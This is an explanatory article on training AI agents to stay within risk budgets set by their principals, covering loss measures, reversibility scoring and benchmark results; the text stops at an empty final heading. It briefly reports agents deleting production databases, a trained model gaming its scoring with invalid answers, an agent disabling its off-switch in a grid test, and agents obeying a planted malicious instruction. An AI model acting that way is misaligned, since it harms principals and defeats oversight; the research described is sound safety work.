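# Training AI agents to respect risk budgets set by their principals

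## What is a risk budget, and what counts as respecting one?

A risk budget is a numerical limit on how much an AI agent may lose, expose or irreversibly change, over a stated period or task, while it acts for someone else. An agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, such as by placing orders, moving money or editing databases. Some of these actions can't be undone. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) cites AI coding agents that deleted production databases and wiped home directories with single commands in 2025 and 2026. An organisation that still wants agents to do the work has good reason to state in advance how much loss it will accept. It is an open question whether developers can train an agent to stay within that limit, or whether something outside the agent must always enforce it.

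### A purchasing agent with €10,000 to lose

A furniture maker hands its purchasing to an AI agent and tells it that it may cause at most €10,000 of unrecoverable loss in a month. The firm is the *principal*, the user or organisation that the agent acts for and that sets the limit. Early in the month the agent orders €40,000 of timber in the wrong grade. The supplier takes it back for a 5% fee, so the firm loses €2,000. This is the *residual loss*, which is what remains after every available refund, repair or reversal. A week later the agent pays a non-refundable €7,000 deposit on custom hinges. Nothing has gone wrong with the order, but the firm would lose the deposit if the hinge maker went out of business. The firm's *exposure* is this loss that could still follow from commitments already made.

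The agent has €8,000 left if only realised losses count, and €1,000 if exposure counts too. A firm that has not decided whether exposure counts has not really set a limit. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) takes the cautious approach and charges every action, before it happens, with a deliberately high estimate of its residual loss.

A *resource budget*, by contrast, limits what the agent is certain to consume: tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), tool calls, steps, or money. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides such budgets into internal ones, mainly the tokens used in an agent's own reasoning, and external ones, the money, time and inventory that its actions commit. The purchasing agent could spend €200,000 on sound stock and lose nothing, or cause a loss by sending one free email that cancels a valuable contract. Most experiments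 on language-model agents concern resource budgets, presumably because tokens and steps are easy to count. Applying their results to losses requires further argument.

The furniture maker's instruction is also incomplete. A usable limit states a quantity, a unit, a period, a scope and what happens when the agent reaches it. The firm has given the quantity (unrecoverable loss), the unit (euros) and, loosely, the period. If the period is a calendar month, the agent could lose €10,000 on the 31st and another €10,000 on the 1st; a rolling thirty days would rule that out. The firm hasn't specified the scope, so if it runs five copies of the agent, it is unclear whether they share the €10,000 or get €10,000 each. Scope matters in Mohammadi's example, where fifty procurement agents may each place orders of up to $50,000 and their owner tolerates $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. When an alert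 about rising prices makes buying sensible for all of them at once, every order passes its own check, but the total far exceeds $250,000.

The firm also did not settle whether the agent should refuse, stop work, or ask a human when it reaches the limit. Asking helps only if the human has time to think. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 after alerting its human supervisor 0.2 seconds before impact. In Mohammadi's design, a human authority can approve an action beyond the limit, but the system records the approval as a separate exception and leaves the budget unchanged.

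Losses are uncertain, so a limit of "at most" some loss may need a probability attached. The limit can then be set using a measure such as value at risk (the loss that the agent has, say, a 95% chance of not exceeding) or conditional value at risk (the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases).

### How such an agent learns

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and today it is usually a trained neural network. The purchasing agent would probably be a *language-model agent*, which is built around a network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token. Software uses the network's output to operate tools, such as a supplier's catalogue or a payment form, returns the results to the network as more text, and repeats the loop until the task ends.

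Developers first train the model on general text. They then shape its behaviour in *post-training*, where the model imitates examples of good work and then practises through *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. To teach a limit, developers can add a second number, the *cost signal*, which measures how much of the budget each action uses. For the purchasing agent, the reward might be money saved and the cost signal might be euros of residual loss.

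### Limits and risk aversion

Keeping to a risk budget is different from being cautious. Suppose the purchasing agent is offered a contract with even odds of earning €200,000 or permanently losing €12,000. A very risk-averse agent that weighs a lost euro five times as heavily as a gained one would still sign, because the expected gain is €100,000 and the expected loss, weighted five times, is only €30,000. An agent under the €10,000 budget must not sign, however large the possible gain, because it could lose more than its budget allows. If the contract instead offered even odds of earning €5,000 or losing €4,000, the risk-averse agent would decline, but the agent under the budget could accept if it had €4,000 of room left.

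A risk-averse agent maximises *gain − λ × risk*, where λ is the weight it gives to risk. An agent with a risk budget *B* maximises *gain* subject to *loss ≤ B*.

Papers on AI agents do not always distinguish a limit on risk from a penalty for it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) gives agents a "reliability / risk budget" alongside budgets for money and human attention, but its formula subtracts expected failure loss, multiplied by a weight, from expected value. A large enough expected gain can therefore justify any expected loss that no separate mandatory rule forbids. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) uses both a weighted penalty on risk and a maximum that the risk of a chosen action may not exceed. But that maximum applies to each action separately, and only resource costs accumulate against a total, so an agent could take many small risks without breaking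 the limit.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a principal can get the effect of a risk budget by picking a cautious model. The study offered current models choices between a sure amount and an even chance of more or less. A risk-neutral chooser takes whichever option is worth more on average, while a risk-averse one gives up some average value for certainty. Most models were close to risk-neutral in most of the realistic scenarios, with Claude Opus 5 the main exception. In plain money gambles, the frontier models also grew more cautious as the stakes rose, but caution that increases gradually does not set a fixed limit as a budget does. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gave up about 10% of a gamble's average value at $10 and 24% at $10 million.

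Mikaelson and colleagues also found a contrary result. When a scenario stated a hard consequence for falling below some level (a bridge closes, regulators seize a bank), some models treated the threshold as inviolable and hardly changed their choices under any rewording. The evidence comes from three matched cases involving single choices, with no running total to keep, and the researchers call their explanation tentative. Still, it suggests that it helps for a principal to state what happens if the limit is crossed.

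### Staying inside, and how to get there

Respecting a risk budget has to mean keeping the possible loss within the limit at the moment of acting, at the confidence level the principal has set. The actual loss is not enough to judge by, because an agent can finish the month under a €10,000 limit by luck. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver whose financial adviser stakes the retirement fund on one wild bet and wins. The saver has lost something only if people care about the risk itself, and not just about risk as a means to money. A budget can be defined without settling that question, because an agent that gambles €50,000 of the firm's money and wins will lose in some other month. Respecting the budget also has to include doing the work, since an agent that buys nothing loses nothing, and a record of compliance is worth little without a record of the work done.

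There are three methods of getting an agent to comply with a risk budget, and they fail in different ways. One is *instruction*, which means writing the limit into the prompt. *AlphaAgents* (2025), a system of language-model stock analysts, shows that prompts can change an agent's decisions, but only coarsely. A risk-averse prompt produced a "sell" on a company where a risk-neutral prompt produced a "buy", but the researchers dropped a risk-seeking prompt because its results were so close to the risk-neutral ones.

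*Training* changes the policy itself so that the agent normally stays within budget. Its typical danger is *distribution shift*, where the conditions of use differ from those of training.

*Outside enforcement* leaves the policy unchanged and adds a *shield*, a component that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a gate that prices each action conservatively and lets it run only if the price fits the remaining reserve. Otherwise, the gate downgrades the action or escalates the decision. A spending cap on a company card is a simpler version of the same idea. Because a good enough gate can keep even a reckless agent within budget, the effect of training is measured by *natural compliance*, the share of runs that end within budget when nothing outside the agent cuts them off.

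*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* distinguishes insurance, which transfers a loss, from review or refusal, which can prevent it. An insurance payout may bring the firm's residual loss back under €10,000 without restoring the deleted database.

### Who sets the number

Banks worked with such limits long before AI agents existed. In a July 2013 draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2013), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, defined a firm's risk appetite as the total level and types of risk it is willing to assume, within its capacity, to reach its objectives. The draft called for quantitative limits, and for qualitative statements where risks are hard to measure. The final principles, issued that November, also set out the responsibilities of the board and senior management. Control engineers face a similar problem when a controller has to run a chemical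 plant as cheaply as it can while keeping temperature and pressure within fixed bounds. Reinforcement learning can express this kind of problem as a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent makes a sequence of choices to maximise reward while keeping a cost under a limit. A risk budget is closer to the bank's version in that losses add up over the month.

Under the banking scheme, the furniture maker's owners would set the limits from the top down, using figures that the technology can't supply. They would judge that the firm could survive a loss of €100,000, decide to risk €25,000 a month across the whole business, and allot €10,000 of that to the purchasing agent.

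A sole trader or a private user has no board, and may never have set a numerical limit on losses. In OpenAI-funded work for the research group Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and colleagues ask how an agent should treat risk on such a person's behalf, and describe two models. Developers calibrate a *proxy agent* to take the risks its user would take. With an *off-the-shelf tool*, developers fix the settings and the user picks from a menu, much as savers choose between conservative, moderate and aggressive pension portfolios with published track records.

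The proxy needs good evidence about the user's attitude to risk, and Clatterbuck and colleagues are sceptical that it can get it. Economists often measure this attitude by having people choose between hypothetical lotteries, but the choices vary so much with the stakes, framing and method that different methods rank the same people in different orders. People are also more cautious when the money is real. Their actual past choices are more valid evidence. Asking people directly can also help. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, asking how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest that developers sort users into five broad classes by their answer on a scale from 0 to 10, match each class to a ready-made agent, and let that agent adjust within one domain, such as travel, without applying what it learns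 there to another, such as health. On balance, they lean towards treating agents as tools rather than proxies.

A newer experiment offers some evidence in favor of using lotteries. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people make 13 lottery choices, with a bonus at stake, and then write instructions for an AI agent. The agent correctly predicted 74% of a person's later decisions from the choices, 71% from the written instructions, and 65% with neither. Just two choices could predict as well as the written instructions. But the later decisions were also lotteries, so the experiment doesn't address the older complaint that lottery choices do not predict behavior in other settings. Excluding ties, only 56% of participants delegated their decisions to the more accurate version of the agent, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

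None of this yields a figure like €10,000. A score of 3 out of 10 shows that the owner is cautious, but a developer can't use it to work out how much the firm can lose before it misses payroll. The principal has to state the limit, though their attitude to risk can guide how the agent behaves within it.

### What a developer may still forbid

The principal's budget limits one kind of loss, but it doesn't permit every action that stays within that limit. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers owe a duty of care to users and everyone else their agents affect, and should put guardrails around the risks an agent will take. They describe a self-driving car that endangers other people by going 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because its user is highly averse to the risk of being late. The purchasing agent could likewise buy cheap foam without a fire certificate, lose the firm no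 money and stay well within its €10,000 limit. A developer may still forbid the purchase, because the people who will sit on the sofas never agreed to the risk.

Protecting principals from themselves is harder to justify. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss Lara Buchak's view that anyone choosing for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. They object that lost opportunities are harms too, so this default is itself strongly risk-averse. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, explains why users and developers may disagree in good faith. A user faces decisions one at a time and can reasonably be cautious about each, but a developer is responsible for thousands of similar decisions, and risk neutrality across all of them almost certainly gives a better total outcome.

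That argument requires the losses to be largely independent, but agents that share a model and a news feed may incur losses together. In Mohammadi's simulation of the fifty procurement agents, the owner's exposure reached 2.4 times the tolerated amount on average, although every purchase was within its limit. A developer who can see that a thousand customers' agents are about to make the same purchase may have grounds to hold each agent below the budget its principal set.

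## How can loss, exposure and irreversibility be put into numbers?

Nobody knows at the start of the month how much the furniture maker's purchasing agent will lose, so "at most €10,000" has to refer to a range of possible losses. If *L* is the month's total loss and *B* is the limit, the firm could mean at least five things by keeping *L* within *B*. Two hypothetical policies show how much the choice between these meanings matters. Policy A loses €5,000 every month. Policy B loses nothing in 96% of months and €100,000 in the other 4%.

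| What the firm might mean | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average loss stays within the limit | E[*L*] ≤ *B* | €5,000: passes | €4,000: passes |
| A breach is unlikely | P(*L* > *B*) ≤ 5% | 0%: passes | 4%: passes |
| The 95% value at risk (VaR) stays within the limit | smallest *x* with P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ 95% is ≤ *B* | €5,000: passes | €0: passes |
| The 95% conditional value at risk (CVaR) stays within the limit | average of *L* over the worst 5% of months is ≤ *B* | €5,000: passes | €80,000: fails |
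| No month may break the limit | *L* ≤ *B* in every run | €5,000: passes | €100,000: fails |

The second and third rows are the same test in different notation, because the VaR is within €10,000 exactly when the chance of losing more than €10,000 is 5% or less. Policy B passes with a VaR of zero, which is lower than policy A's. The result depends heavily on the chosen percentage. At 99% instead of 95%, policy B's VaR is €100,000.

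The worst 5% of policy B's months are the 4% in which it loses €100,000 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average loss across them is €80,000. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that gives the same number without sorting the months. The 95% CVaR is the smallest value of *t* + E[max(*L* − *t*, 0)] / 0.05 over all thresholds *t*. For policy B, the smallest value is at *t* = 0, where the formula gives €4,000 / 0.05 = €80,000.

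An agent can meet a limit on average loss by making disasters rare, however large they are. Constrained reinforcement learning normally uses such limits, which Lee and colleagues criticise for neglecting rare catastrophes. Under a VaR limit, the size of losses in the worst 5% of months makes no difference, so training may teach an agent to concentrate its losses in those months. A CVaR limit rewards an agent for making bad months rarer and their losses smaller. But CVaR is still an average, and a policy with a 0.4% chance of losing €100,000 would pass with a CVaR of €8,000. Only the limit in the last row of the table rules that policy out. That limit also rules out a lot of ordinary business, because the agent can never hold commitments whose combined losses could exceed €10,000, however unlikely that is.

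The measure also determines how much of the budget an open commitment uses up. The agent has already lost €2,000 on timber and has a €7,000 deposit with a hinge maker. If the hinge maker has a 3% chance of going bankrupt, the deposit takes up €210 of the budget measured by average loss, nothing by 95% VaR, €4,200 by 95% CVaR, and the full €7,000 if no month may break the limit. The agent therefore has between €1,000 and €8,000 left, depending on the measure.

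Some of these limits are much easier to check than others. A firm that watches policy B for a year has a 61% chance of seeing no loss. If it simulates 1,000 months, its estimate of the average loss will typically be off by about €600, but its estimate of the CVaR by about €12,000, because only the worst fifty months count towards it. The firm needs 59 months in a row without a breach to be 95% confident that the chance of a breach is below 5%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1%. To establish that a breach is impossible, the firm needs a reliable upper bound on what each commitment can cost, which it might get from a contract but not from a track record of any length.

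### Why separate risks do not add up

If the firm runs two agents, whether it can measure each one's risk and add the results depends on the measure. In 1999 the mathematician Philippe Artzner and three co-authors proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of risk, and called a measure that meets them *coherent*. A policy that loses more in every case must not score lower. Adding a guaranteed €1,000 to the loss must add €1,000 to the score, and doubling every loss must double the score. Two risks together must never score more than the sum of their separate scores, a condition called subadditivity. CVaR is coherent, but VaR is not subadditive, as Mohammadi notes.

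Two agents that both follow policy B each have a 95% VaR of zero. If their losses are independent, the chance that at least one has a bad month is 7.8%, which is above 5%, so the pair's VaR is €100,000. If their bad months always coincide, the pair's VaR falls to zero, even though the chance of losing €200,000 rises from 0.16% to 4%. The pair's CVaR rises from €103,200 to €160,000, and it can't exceed the sum of the two agents' individual CVaRs, which are €80,000 each.

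A firm could therefore give each agent its own CVaR allowance and know that the total CVaR is no more than the sum, provided it estimated each agent's losses under conditions that include bad times. In Mohammadi's simulation of procurement agents, each purchase uses up budget equal to the 95th percentile of its residual loss. This charge is 52% of the purchase's value, while the average residual loss is 25%. When the share the firm recovered on each purchase was independent of the others, adding up these charges was overcautious. Agents that used the full budget lost about half the limit, even though a shared alert made many of them buy at once. When one shared event cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, the agents stayed within the declared budget but lost more than the limit in 59% of runs. CVaR charges estimated in calm months would also have been too low, because the event increased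 the losses themselves as well as making them coincide.

Such coincidences are plausible for language-model agents. Mohammadi also analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found that the outside action an agent took depended more on the task than on the agent. When different agents encountered the same malicious instruction planted in a shared document, 84% of them on average took the same outside action.

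A plan can also meet a CVaR limit when it is made and break it later. Suppose a supplier has a 1% chance of failing early in the month, and the agent's plan would lose €50,000 if that happened. On the 1st, the plan's CVaR is exactly €10,000, so it meets the limit. On the 10th, the supplier fails. The same plan now has a CVaR of €50,000, so the agent breaks the limit if it follows the plan.

The firm can hold the agent to the calculation made on the 1st and accept the €50,000 loss as one of the rare cases it agreed to. Or it can recalculate the measure at each stage, feeding each result into the stage before, which avoids the conflict but can be very strict. If there is a 5% chance of trouble, and within that trouble a 5% chance of losing €100,000, the overall CVaR is €5,000. Calculated stage by stage, it is €100,000, because the calculation takes the worst 5% of the worst 5%.

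Lee and colleagues instead apply CVaR to the losses of individual steps, pooled over the whole run, partly so that existing training algorithms can handle the problem. This measure gives a lower score to losses spread evenly over time. If policy A takes its entire €5,000 loss on one of twenty working days, that day is the worst 5%. The score is then twenty times €5,000, or €100,000, even though the policy never loses more than €5,000 in a month. A limit on this score is safe, but much tighter than the one the firm stated.

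### Measuring what an agent can no longer undo

All these measures start from a loss in euros, but an agent can also do damage that nobody has priced. Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to detect such damage from the structure of the environment, by checking what the agent has made impossible.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the world after an action with the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing at that step. For every possible state of the world, they calculate how easily the agent could reach it from each of the two. The measure, *relative reachability*, is the average shortfall:

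*d* = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(after doing nothing; *s*) − *R*(after the action; *s*), 0)

Here *R* is 1 for a state the agent is already in and falls towards 0 as the state takes longer to reach. In the simplest version, *R* is the chance of ever reaching the state. If breaking a vase makes half of all states permanently unreachable, *d* is 0.5. The agent's reward at each step is the task reward minus *β* × *d*, where *β* sets how much side effects matter.

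Both the comparison point and the averaging mattered in experiments on small grids of squares. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the penalty compared the world with one where the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. With a cruder measure, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the comparison state, the agent pushed a box into a corner permanently, because the penalty was no larger than for a recoverable push. Relative reachability with the step-by-step comparison avoided all three mistakes.

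Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge their method's limits. The exact calculation covers every pair of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than a grid. Doing nothing is also a poor comparison for an agent driving on a winding road, because doing nothing would cause a crash and the agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Every state counts equally, so losing access to an arrangement of chairs matters as much as losing a working database. The researchers also chose *β* using a true performance score that was hidden from the agent, and a firm would have no such score.

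Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and estimates how well it could pursue each one after an action and after doing nothing:

penalty = sum over goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(doing nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ is the total future reward the agent could collect if it pursued goal *i* from then on. The method divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the goals when it does nothing, multiplies the result by a weight, and subtracts it from the task reward. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off-switch gains ability, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

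Surprisingly, the goals can be random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. With a perfect model of its environment and the ability to look nine steps ahead, the agent passed all five grid tests, while relative reachability in its original form failed two. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only the next step, and the shutdown came later. Disabling the switch therefore incurred a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with the shutdown itself would have given 250. With a penalty weight above 1, the agent never finished its task. Counting gains is also a problem for a purchasing agent, because a very profitable order makes many goals easier to reach and would therefore be penalised.

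Both methods subtract a penalty instead of setting a limit. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict ban on irreversible change, arguing that a ban would stop an agent from ever breaking eggs to make an omelette. A budget would be a compromise between a penalty and a ban, letting the agent accumulate irreversible change up to a fixed total and then stopping it. Neither group tried this, and a principal would struggle to say what total of *d* is acceptable.

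An agent can also learn from experience what it can undo, instead of calculating reachability in advance. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If a broken vase always comes after an intact one, the step between them is probably irreversible. If either order is equally likely, the agent can probably go back and forth. The agent then avoids actions, or is penalized for them, when the network predicts with high confidence that they are irreversible. On simple tasks this produced policies that never failed and had no side effects, even without a reward to learn from.

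The weakness is that the network learns only from what the agent happens to do. If a purchasing agent never returned goods, the network would learn that orders are final. *Learning to Undo* (2025) makes this criticism and adds that a single cut-off for "irreversible" works badly when situations differ. Its alternative is a running estimate, for each situation and action, of how often the agent gets back to the earlier state within a fixed number of steps. This is simpler, but it still depends on the agent's own habits, and it doesn't measure the time, money or other resources used in getting back.

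### Pricing the tools of language-model agents

Because no one can list every state of a firm's email, bank account and supplier relations, researchers working on language-model agents have mostly gone back to having people write down, tool by tool, what can be undone. This effort should go to the tools that change something. *SABER* (Cuadron Lafuente, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that each additional mistake in a step that changes something cut an agent's odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks, while mistakes in other steps made little or no difference.

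Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those with an exact inverse, those that can be remedied only at a loss (such as a ticket cancelled for a fee), and those that cannot be remedied. If the user changes their mind after the agent has taken an action of the last two kinds, no planning can remove the loss. They summarise a task by its *reversibility ratio*, the share of its available tools that belong to the first two kinds. The ratio is a crude measure of risk because it counts a tool that wipes a database the same as one that cancels a hotel room, and it doesn't account for how often the agent uses either.

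The classes are also hard to assign. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as something the agent can remedy with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, treat a message delivered to outsiders as irreversible, because its readers may remember it. With AI help, they drafted ratings for 536 tools on a five-level scale. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe than the draft. The review wasn't independent, so it doesn't show how often two careful people would disagree, but any uncertainty in the labels carries over to a budget that relies on them.

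Waghmare and Sufi also tested the effects of undoing changes. They edited a file, made a second edit on behalf of a colleague, and then restored the saved original. This erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. In a database test, removing a new table also deleted a row that someone had since added to it, and left the database looking exactly as it had at the start. A measure based on returning to an earlier state would count both as perfect recoveries.

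*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring potential loss than sorting actions into classes does. It scores each proposed tool call from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse scores close to 1, one with a partial remedy scores lower depending on how much the remedy fails to recover, and an irreversible one scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step, and the system blocks anything below 0.80. In simulated customer service with six models and three types of business, average task reward rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations. Four models improved on airline tasks, but the two that had done best there without the system got worse. Kang and colleagues caution that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

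Their score would be a poor measure of how much of a risk budget an action uses. It takes the score of the weakest step, so a hundred small losses score the same as one. It is also a fraction, so an order with a 5% return fee could score 0.95 whether it is worth €40,000, with a fee of €2,000, or €4 million, with a fee of €200,000. A better measure would multiply the amount at stake by the share that nobody can recover, at a chosen level of caution, which is roughly what Mohammadi proposes. That share is hard to estimate. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that the agent benchmarks it reviews mark a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, whether or not the agent kept any way to trace and repair it. Those benchmarks therefore provide little of the recovery data needed to estimate the share.

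### Harms without a defensible price

Suppose the purchasing agent can also see customers' addresses. A price of €500 per leaked address would be hard to defend, because most of the harm falls on people who had no say in setting it. It would also allow the agent to leak twenty addresses within its €10,000 budget.

One option is to set a separate budget for each kind of harm. Mohammadi suggests using a list of numbers when money, data loss, downtime and legal exposure have no common unit, though the simulation tests only money. The furniture maker might allow €10,000, two hours of website downtime and no leaked addresses. It is reasonable to budget two harms separately when the firm wouldn't accept more of one in exchange for less of the other. Separate limits still involve some valuation. If the firm refuses a third hour of downtime that would save it €3,000, it has in effect valued avoiding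 that hour at €3,000 or more. But it can make that judgement about its own website without putting a price on a customer's privacy.

The other reply is to ban agents from taking irreversible actions on their own. The scale that Waghmare and Sufi propose does this, and lets an agent spend a pre-approved budget only on actions that someone can remedy at a known, bounded cost. *AquaMend* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots and other embodied agents that have acted on a mistaken belief. Its method weighs the expected cost of checking the belief against the cost of undoing the work. The comparison excludes any irreversible actions the agent has already taken, and the agent must escalate any correction that would mean undoing one.

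A ban on everything irreversible would be too broad for the furniture maker, because every email to a supplier counts as irreversible on that scale. A ban on an outcome, such as "never leak an address", must hold in every run, and no record of clean runs can prove that it will. The firm can check a narrower rule, such as giving the agent no tool that can both read customer records and send messages outside the company.

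## How well do current agents keep to limits they are told?

The easiest way for the furniture maker to impose its €10,000 limit is to write it into the purchasing agent's instructions. However, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that agents given a budget in their prompt, but not trained on it, often exceed it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 overruns in real deployments, but such overruns build up where nothing caps total spending, so they are weak evidence of how agents treat a limit they know.

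An agent might exceed a stated limit for four reasons. It may lose count of what it has used. It may count correctly but misjudge how much of the budget the rest of the job will use, and so overcommit. It may forget the limit as its context grows longer. Or it may know the limit and break it anyway. The remedy depends on the reason, since showing a running total helps an agent that has lost count but not one that breaks limits knowingly. Few experiments separate the four reasons cleanly, and nearly all of them concern resource budgets or rules of conduct rather than limits on losses.

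### Counting calls and fees

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 tasks. Each task combined about seven kinds of constraint, such as the order in which tools must run, the format of the answer, and caps on tool calls. A program checked every step and reported violations to the model. Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the cases, and none completed 20% of the tasks without a violation. Among the resource limits, models most often broke the cap on total tool calls, even though following it should only require counting. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because training rewards models for eventually succeeding through trial and error. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. With it switched on, GPT-5.1 followed caps on individual tools better but the cap on total calls worse.

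After a warning, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. Opus broke more rules than GPT-5.2 but finished more tasks with every constraint eventually met, about 34% against 24%. That is a good trade for a formatting rule, which a second attempt can satisfy, but a poor one for a budget, because a purchasing agent can't recover €2,000 it has already spent by trying again. The share of tasks completed with no violation at all is a better measure for budgets, and GPT-5.2 led on it with 18%.

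CCTU can't show whether a model lost count or was never counting. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) offers slightly more evidence on this. Most models made fewer tool calls when each call cost more, but they still systematically made more than their prompt allowed. When the prompt left the cost implicit, no model regulated its use. The paper attributes this to poor internal tracking of the budget.

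*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that did not have to track their own spending, because the software reported it after every call. Each task came with a money budget and a set of tools at different prices per call. Strong models still went over budget frequently because they repeated failed calls and explored unproductively, which suggests that they misjudged how much more they would have to spend to get an answer. More advanced reasoning models kept within budget more often, but were so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than the budget allowed.

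An agent that overruns its budget may not have been close to finishing. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens in which to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable tools. Many used all of them, and the software cut them off. When the researchers let those runs continue, some improved substantially, but the number that did worse than the underlying model working directly only fell from 48 to 47 of the 60 runs.

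### Forecasting the rest of the job

In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues studied forecasting separately from doing the work. They recorded five models carrying out tasks with no budget in force, then replayed each run to the model that had produced it, stopping after each turn to add a summary of what it had used so far. At each stop, the model had to give a range for how much more it would need, or declare that it could no longer finish within a stated budget. The researchers could score every answer because they knew how each run had ended. Tokens used for estimating did not count towards the task's usage.

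Three of the four environments used internal budgets, mainly tokens. In these, the models solved box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban), answered questions that needed several searches (Search-R1) and repaired real software (SWE-bench). The fourth, Warehouse, used external budgets. The models ran a simulated manufacturing firm for 24 weeks, with linked limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. Each model completed 64 runs on SWE-bench and 128 in each of the other environments.

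For runs that succeeded, an estimate scored zero if its range missed the true remaining cost. Otherwise its score was

1 − (width of the range ÷ true remaining cost),

with a minimum of zero. If the model really needed another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scored 0.7, and a range of 500 to 1,500 scored nothing, because a range that wide is little use for planning. Declaring a successful run impossible also scored zero.

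In all 20 combinations of model and environment, wrong estimates were more often too low than too high, and weaker models were more optimistic. The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their confidence dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when there was little left to save.

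Success at a task correlated only weakly with accuracy in forecasting its cost. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match, but they give the same figure for three different pairs of measures, so it is safer to treat the correlation as weak than to rely on the exact value. The table shows how often each model succeeded and, for its successful runs, how often its predicted range contained the true remaining cost.

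| Model | SWE-bench: tasks solved | SWE-bench: range correct | Search-R1: tasks solved | Search-R1: range correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 75.8% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 71.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 68.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 35.2% | 0.0% |

In Warehouse, Gemini did best, with half of its ranges correct. But a straight-line projection from average spending so far, which a firm could do in a spreadsheet, often predicted dollars spent about as well as the models did.

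Even these flawed forecasts were somewhat useful. Stopping each run at the model's first forecast that success was impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training improved some kinds of forecast much more than others. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban runs. Imitating worked examples alone raised its accuracy at judging whether a run could still succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. The share of its predicted cost ranges that contained the true value rose from 10.5% to only 47%, even with reinforcement learning added. Training on wider ranges pushed that share above 90% but made the ranges too imprecise to be useful. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples failed completely. The model either called everything impossible or exploited the scoring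 with answers in an invalid format.

The 47% comes from one puzzle and may not be a general upper limit. The same small model, trained on Warehouse spending, gave ranges that contained the true cost 78.5% of the time. But training transferred poorly between tasks. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on Search-R1, or the reverse, earned only 17% to 36% as much reward as they had on the original task. So a developer who wants a purchasing agent to forecast its spending should probably train it on purchasing.

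None of these results measure compliance directly, because the agents weren't held to a budget during the recorded runs. The dollar figures in Warehouse also measure spending rather than losses. Learning to forecast losses from recorded runs would probably be harder, because most runs don't include an event like a supplier's bankruptcy.

### Whether the limit survives a long job

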